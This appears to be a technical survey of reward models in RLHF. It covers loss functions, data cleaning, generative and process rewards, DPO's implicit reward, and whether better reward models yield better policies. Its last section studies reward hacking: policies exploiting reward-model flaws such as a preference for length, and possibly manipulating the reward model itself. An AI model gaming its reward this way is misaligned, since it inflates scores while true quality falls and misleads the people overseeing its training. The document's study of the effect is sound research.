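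Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help. These are the average scores for reward models that started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and were trained on the Tülu 3 mix.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, the second epoch added about three points. At the highest rate, every extra epoch lowered the score. The right number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate. This might explain part of the disagreement with Cohere, whose main training stage peaked at a learning rate of 0.00004, although the models and data also differed. At the other extreme, *Pragma-VL* (2026) trained a reward model for text and images for seven epochs at a rate of 0.000001, on fewer than 14,000 scored examples.

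High accuracy on held-out pairs can be a sign of a problem with the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, considers 68–75% good and says that higher accuracy often means the model has learned quirks of the labelling. Held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same quirks, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

### Ties and the zero point

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. If a labeller has to choose between two equally good answers, the loss still pushes their scores apart. Many developers drop such pairs. Cohere keeps them and replaces the fixed label with a target probability q:

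$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here d is the score gap. A tied pair gets a q of 0.5, so the loss is lowest at a gap of zero, where it is 0.693, and rises to 0.813 at a gap of 1. For its most reliable preferences, Cohere sets q to 0.999, which makes the loss lowest at a gap of about 6.9. If q were 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

Ties between correct answers matter in PPO because the policy learns from any difference in their scores. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. If "red" scores much higher than "green", PPO trains the policy to say "red" every time. The benchmark therefore checks that all correct answers score above all incorrect ones, and that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee that a reward model will pass these checks. One small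 Skywork reward model scored 84.4 on safety and 79.4 on staying on topic, but only 34.0 on ties.

Since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, some developers centre them on zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends subtracting a running average, but gives no experimental support. Another method adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which would move scores of 1.2 and 0.2 towards 0.5 and −0.5 without changing the gap. Centring helps mainly when a program combines the score with a fixed number, such as the penalty for an unfinished answer. Subtracting one average from all scores doesn't make them comparable between prompts.

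### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Human labels cost $2 to $5 per comparison, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, so labelling 26 million pairs would cost at least $52 million. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead collected 40 million existing pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used a limited amount of human work to clean them.

Skywork-Reward-V2 started with the 80,000-pair Skywork mix and built up to about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people checked some of the pairs, using a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code. A reward model trained on the data so far then ranked the human-checked pairs. When it ranked a pair wrongly, a program looked for similar unchecked pairs, and a group of language models labelled them, using human-checked examples in the prompt. For the remaining tens of millions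 of pairs, the program kept the original label if the best reward model agreed with it and sent most of the others to the language models. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

The process left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs also beat the earlier model, with an average of 75.2. The starting model also mattered, since Qwen3 8B trained on the same pairs averaged only 79.3.

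In an early version of the dataset, a reward model trained with 12 million extra uncleaned pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3, though the result also depended on how people did the checking.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
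| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, because the sets of pairs used in this test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The last gain suggests that careful checking matters more than involving a person. These tests cover only the first of the eight rounds.

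Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs they had discarded and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must therefore have been wrong. The method can still miss a wrong label if the reward model makes the same mistake. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead weights examples in mixed data according to the task the reward model has to do.

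### Rewards that give more than one number

A single score doesn't show why one answer is better. Other designs give more detail or avoid learned scores. For the yeast answer, they might produce the following.

| Kind of reward | Output |
|---|---|
| Single score | 1.2 |
| Attribute scores | Accuracy 4.5, helpfulness 4.0, brevity 3.5 |
| Written judgement | A comparison with the flour answer, then a verdict |
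| Rubric | Names yeast: yes. Says where the gas comes from: yes. Says why dough holds the gas: no. |
| Process reward | A score after each sentence |
| Verifiable rule | Nothing, because no simple program can check the explanation |

*Pragma-VL* scores attributes with several heads on one network to balance safety and helpfulness. It trains the heads with the Bradley–Terry loss on 7,853 preference pairs and with squared error on 13,802 examples that have absolute scores. The absolute scores set the zero point, which preference pairs alone can't do.

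PPO still requires a single number, and the reward model can't determine how much each attribute should count, so someone has to decide. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. If helpfulness counts for 70% and safety for 30%, the first scores higher, 0.69 to 0.59.

**Written judgements.** A generative reward model keeps its normal output layer and writes its assessment as text. In the simplest version, the developer asks whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. Newer versions write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This makes training harder, because the model could write many different lines of reasoning, and the preference probability is an average over all of them. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative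 Preference Modeling* (2025) derives a way to estimate the gradient from sampled reasoning.

Because the reasoning is sampled, the model can reach different verdicts on the same pair. *RightDiff* (2026) uses this variation to select pairs for reinforcement learning. After SFT, it has the model judge each pair eight times and keeps 5,000 that the model gets right two to six times. Pairs that the model always gets right or always gets wrong offer no contrast between good and bad reasoning.

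A model can also reach the correct preference for bad reasons. For the training data in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a large Qwen model writes criteria for each pair, a verdict on each criterion and a final preference. The developers discard judgements whose final preference contradicts the dataset's label, but a judgement can pass this check with a wrong verdict on one criterion, so they also use 10,000 examples that each cover a single criterion.

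Numerical ratings from generative models are often too coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, several of the four answers to a prompt often got the same rating. If three answers all get an 8, the ratings give PPO no basis for favouring one over the others. Generating a written judgement for every rollout also takes far more computation than outputting a single score.

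**Rubrics.** A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. *CE-RM* (2026) trains a model to write criteria for a prompt and then score each answer separately against the same list. It converts ordinary preference labels into separate rewards for the criteria and for the evaluations. To get useful training examples, it filters the 80,000-pair Skywork mix down to about 29,000 pairs that a small model ranked correctly at most 60% of the time.

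A rubric misses faults that its criteria don't cover. An answer to the bread question could meet every criterion in the table and still contain the false claim that yeast is a mineral.

Results from 2025 on RewardBench 2 show that these designs can fail in very different ways. LMUnit scores answers against written criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as a general-purpose judge.

| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic | Ties |
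|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, single score | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B, rubric | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

Gemini's lead in mathematics fits the idea that working through a problem helps a model judge a solution. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show how much each design contributes. Newer judges may have closed some of the gaps.

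**Process rewards.** A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can show where an error is, such as a wrong sign in the third of five steps. A single score marks down the whole solution. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ordinary reward model can score steps by applying its head to the hidden state after each one. A value model also gives a number for an unfinished answer, but that number predicts the final reward under the current policy, whereas a process reward rates the step itself.

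Training a reward model on individual steps requires a label for each step, which takes more work than labelling whole answers. Labellers also have to decide how to mark a step that follows correctly from a wrong one. Outside mathematics and code, it's often unclear where one step ends and the next begins.

**Verifiable rules.** A program that compares a final answer with the known solution needs no training and has no learned preferences, but it can still be wrong. When Malik and colleagues built the mathematics part of their benchmark, exact matching failed on rounding, units and long answers, and a language model used as a grader also made mistakes, so they checked every example by hand. Rules that check whether an answer follows instructions have a different problem, because an answer can obey "start each word with the next letter of the alphabet" and still be useless.

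Rewards for code depend on the quality of the tests, because tests with errors or gaps mislabel solutions. *CodeScaler* (2026) therefore starts from 24,000 problems with verified tests. It trained a Qwen3 8B policy on these problems and saved the programs the policy wrote during training. It then trained a reward model to score programs that passed every test above programs that failed any. The rejected answers also included correct-looking code written for a different problem, so that the reward model has to check whether the code fits the question. The resulting model can score code that has no tests, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong in ways a good test wouldn't be.

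### Why DPO's implicit reward generalizes differently

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward, β log(π_θ / π_ref), scores any answer, but it tends to rank answers poorly. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Two Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B got 64.7% and 68.0%. However, the three models trained on different data, which could account for the difference.

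Razin and colleagues removed that difference by training explicit reward models, which have a separate head, and implicit ones from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same loss. Only the way of computing the score differed. They then tested the reward models on new pairs like those in training, on pairs with different wording, and on pairs from other fields. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 created the different wording by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French or Spanish. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs per model.

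| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The gap was wider in a smaller experiment, where Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had taught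 the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the answers were reworded.

The cause lies in what each score depends on. Suppose training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden states alone. One step on a pair then changes the explicit reward for some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

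where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice. The reward rises if the hidden state of the new answer is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. Hidden states reflect meaning, so "I agree" and "That's right" can move together even though they share no words.

The implicit reward is computed from token probabilities. Making "agree" more likely at some point in a text takes probability away from other words, including synonyms. The formula for the implicit reward therefore contains an extra factor for every pair of tokens. This factor is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ. When it is negative, a similar hidden state lowers the reward.

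Razin and colleagues prove a result for an extreme case in which the hidden states are fixed and each answer is one token. Training the implicit model then changes the output weights only for tokens that appear in the preference pairs. Any two tokens that appear in none of the pairs keep equal rewards, so the implicit model can only guess between them. The explicit model can still rank them if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. Real training also changes the hidden states, but the experiments with full training show the same pattern.

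Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. It couldn't produce a single correct route, so learning to recognize good answers evidently doesn't require learning to write them.

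In the third row of the table, the implicit models trained on general conversation beat the explicit ones on mathematics and code by almost ten points. Reliance on particular tokens doesn't explain this result, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. A developer who plans to score answers in a field missing from the preference data would have to test both kinds of model.

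## Does a better reward model produce a better language model?

A better reward model produces a better language model up to a point, but most of the improvement researchers see when they test the reward model directly does not carry over to the policy.

The test that needs the least compute measures the reward model's accuracy on the stored answers of a benchmark such as RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Best-of-N sampling tests the reward model on fresh answers. A language model writes N answers to each question, and a benchmark grades the one the reward model scores highest. Neither test trains the policy, so to find out how good a policy the reward model produces, a developer has to run PPO, which can take days.

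### Four reward models, one policy

Ivison and colleagues trained two reward models with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, all starting from Tülu 2. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, HelpSteer and PRM800k. For the best-of-N test, the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B generated 16 answers to each question, and each reward model selected one from the same 16. They then used PPO to train that SFT model against each reward model separately, with prompts from UltraFeedback.

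| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | about 51 | 56.8 | 46.0 | |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

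The reward models differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench and by about four in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best-of-16 average covers fewer benchmarks than the policy average, so the two averages can't be compared directly. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench was the weakest. However, Ivison and colleagues' two scores for one PPO configuration differ by half a point, so these policy differences are close to the noise.

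The evidence for a real gain is strongest for the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. The policy trained with it scored five points higher on GSM8K than the policy trained with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, which accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise in the average. However, the runs with 70B reward models also used a lower β, so the size of the reward model may not explain the whole gain.

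RewardBench's category scores suggest why the mix improved the policy so little. At 13 billion parameters, the mix raised the reward model's safety score from 52.2 to 85.9 and its chat score from 74.3 to 97.2. But the policy already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks before PPO, so a better reward model had little room to improve its safety. At 70 billion parameters, the mix lowered the reward model's reasoning score from 74.8 to 65.9. The reasoning category consists mostly of code, and Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange pairs caused the drop.

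Best-of-16 correctly predicted the best policy but poorly predicted its individual skills. When the 70B mix reward model picked from 16 answers to each GSM8K question, its picks were right 67.5% of the time, the highest of the four reward models, but the policy trained with it reached only 51.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, its picks won 19.0% of comparisons, the lowest of the four, while its policy won 31.6%, the highest. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to score answers to the test questions themselves, whereas PPO used it to score answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, so whatever the policy learned had to carry over to the test.

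### Seventeen reward models for Tülu 3

Malik and colleagues compared many more reward models in 2025, with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B as the language model. They first ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven benchmarks. A reward model's average result across the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones often got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

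They then ran PPO with 17 reward models on prompts from the Tülu 3 preference mix, and scored each policy's best checkpoint on nine tasks. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on these tasks, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 60.3. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
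| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models started from a version of Tülu 3 8B, were trained on the Tülu 3 pairs with their proper labels, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The nine policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark is more useful for spotting very bad reward models. Three that were trained on flipped labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

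The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better than all the others on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The highest-scoring reward model left the policy's score about where it started. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs also did worse than expected, with policies at 57.0 and 58.5. Their starting model matched the policy, but PPO's prompts came from a different collection than the reward model's training data.

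Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself. The evidence for a drop in performance is strong, but its cause is less clear. They reran the Llama-based reward models with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the drop remained. But doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β, and score ranges vary greatly between reward models. Testing two nearby values therefore doesn't rule out that a β poorly matched to the scores caused part of the drop.

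Training can also succeed when the reward model and the policy start from different models. *Nemotron-Cascade* built its reward model on Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct and used it to train policies built on Qwen3. One 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on Arena-Hard. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so they are if anything more closely related than the two Qwen models. The larger reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* may have scored unfamiliar answers more accurately, and the prompts used to train the policies also came from the reward model's training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* used GRPO without a KL penalty, so its results may not carry over exactly to PPO.

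Nvidia's team also trained reward models of several sizes on the same kind of data. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion. The smaller reward models gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality, so the policies trained with them lost more on Arena-Hard when the scoring corrected for style. Much like Malik and colleagues, the team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't necessarily lead to the best policy.

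### Why correct rankings aren't enough

Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while PPO also uses the differences between them, because an advantage depends on how far the reward is from the value model's prediction. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train the policy very slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to generate.

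Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance. For a prompt x, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers, y and y′, sampled independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to the bread question, and two reward models score them.

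| Answer | Probability | True quality | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Correct but vague | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The narrow reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. The wide one puts the wrong answer above the vague one, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for each logit is

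$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Under the narrow reward model, r̄ is 0.508, so the gradient for the clear answer is 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0024. Under the wide one, r̄ is 0.28 and the gradient is 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, which is 60 times as large. If the learning rate is 1, a single step raises the policy's average true quality from 0.400 to 0.401 with the narrow reward model and to 0.420 with the wide one, in spite of its mistake. Best-of-16 would barely tell the two apart. A batch of 16 answers includes a clear one 97% of the time, and both reward models would pick it.

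Multiplying the narrow reward model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but the problem isn't always just one of scale. A reward model can use most of its range on answers that the policy never writes. If it scores gibberish at −5 and every sensible answer at about 0.5, its scores look well spread over a broad test set but are nearly useless for this policy. Whitening the advantages in PPO helps somewhat because it rescales the whole batch. However, it can't restore the differences on particular prompts where the scores bunch together, and it magnifies the value model's errors along with the signal.

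Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the policy at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. It was already known that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly as training proceeds, because its rates of change are small too. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas PPO estimates its gradients from samples.

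A further theorem shows that, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, but training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers incorrectly can be fast, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest.

To test how much this matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preference so that they could measure true quality exactly. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs written by the policy itself and taking the rest from UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial one by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale.

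| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, some learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a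 handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the exact values mean little.

The table also shows how an ordinary benchmark could mislead a developer. UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, as a benchmark's answers usually do. The reward model that had never seen the policy's own answers looks better on UltraFeedback than the one trained entirely on them, but it is less accurate on the policy's answers and separates them less well.

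Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and the most effective reward model varied by policy. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. Poor separation between responses might also explain why the Llama-based reward models failed with Tülu 3, though Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

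Most of these experiments used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model. Razin and colleagues also ran some of them with GRPO. They didn't use PPO because of the resources it requires, so the size of the effect with PPO is uncertain.

### Which prompts to train on

PPO's prompts need no labels, so choosing them carefully may be an easy way to train a particular skill. Ivison and colleagues tried this with mathematics. They ran PPO with each of their four reward models on three sets of prompts: questions from GSM8K's training set, mathematics prompts from UltraFeedback and two collections of real conversations, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. They found the mathematics prompts for the second set by having Tülu 2 70B tag each candidate prompt with its subject.

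When PPO used GSM8K's own training questions and a 70B reward model, the best policy got 62% of the test questions right, up from 46% for the SFT model. The best result with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts was 58%. The GSM8K runs used only the questions, not the solutions, and the reward model supplied all the scores. Using a 70B reward model to pick from the SFT model's answers did better, at 67%, but required generating 16 answers to every question.

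The new prompts didn't help when the reward model was weaker. With the 13B UltraFeedback model, the policy did worse on GSM8K after training on either kind of mathematics prompt than on the UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mix model and the 70B UltraFeedback model performed poorly with the prompts taken from conversations. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization, since these prompts differed from the ones in the reward models' training data.

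They then looked for a broader gain by combining UltraFeedback's prompts with 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts, and drawing 60,908 at random from the combined set.

| Reward model | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, combined prompts | Change on GSM8K | Change in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| 13B, mix | 61.6 | 60.9 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
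| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| 70B, mix | 61.8 | 61.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

The average fell slightly in all four cases, and even mathematics and coding didn't improve consistently. Using all the prompts, without cutting the total, didn't help either. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback is already varied enough that extra mathematics and code only leave less room for other tasks. On Llama 3 8B with a 70B reward model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 with the combined prompts, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. This was a single run, and such a large drop may mean that training went wrong in some other way.

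*Nemotron-Cascade* reports similar trouble with GRPO. Training often became unstable or collapsed when it included prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Leaving mathematics prompts in this stage lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, by 2%. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore takes its prompts from the reward model's preference data and removes mathematics and competitive programming, which it trains in later stages with programs that check the answers.

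## What goes wrong when training pushes too hard on the reward?

Suppose a reward model scores long answers slightly higher than they deserve. Early in PPO this does little harm, because the policy can also raise its score by getting more facts right. Once it has made the easy improvements, adding length may be the simplest way to gain more reward, and the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

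### Measuring it with a stand-in for people

Tracking over-optimization requires comparing the reward model's score with true quality throughout training, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

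The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}]}$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π_init. The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The starting policy has an average gold score of 0.

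In the PPO formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can move the peak a long way. The gold scores below use a = 1 and two invented values of b.

| KL divergence | Gold score, b = 0.40 | Gold score, b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

Early in training, the two reward models look almost equally good. At a divergence of 148, one policy has lost all its gain, while the other has kept most of it.

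In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a stayed nearly constant for PPO, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at 60,000, where it still held.

More preference data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same pairs gave no better gold score than making one, but using four times as many pairs improved the score a lot. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, and that later researchers have usually taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its preference data can support.

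A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller policy's. The choice between PPO and best-of-N had a bigger effect. PPO moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

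### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a proxy score of r̂, the average true quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid \hat r]=\hat r\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

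If the noise in the score varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but quality still rises as the score rises.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies do this in other experiments.

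"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes a case that its formulas don't cover, in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that the formulas might fail for more capable ones. Because the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiment can't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, and the proxy and gold models may share flaws that a person would notice.

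### DPO without a reward model

DPO has no separate score to exploit, yet its results follow the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is wide enough). They tried seven values of β for each loss and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

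As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With a low β, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model was less affected. Of the three losses, IPO over-optimized the least, and it showed little or no over-optimization with the largest model.

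Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well, so the match isn't strong evidence for their formula.

The cause must be somewhat different in DPO, since no reward model scores unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues point to an example from Xu and colleagues with three possible answers, where a policy can minimize the DPO loss while favouring an answer that appears in no preference pair. They show that this can also happen when two labels for the same pair contradict each other.

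Length explains only part of the damage, since a version of DPO that penalizes length still over-optimized, and may have done so more severely. The usual training measurements for DPO, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, had little relation to the win rate, so developers have to test the policy's own answers during training.

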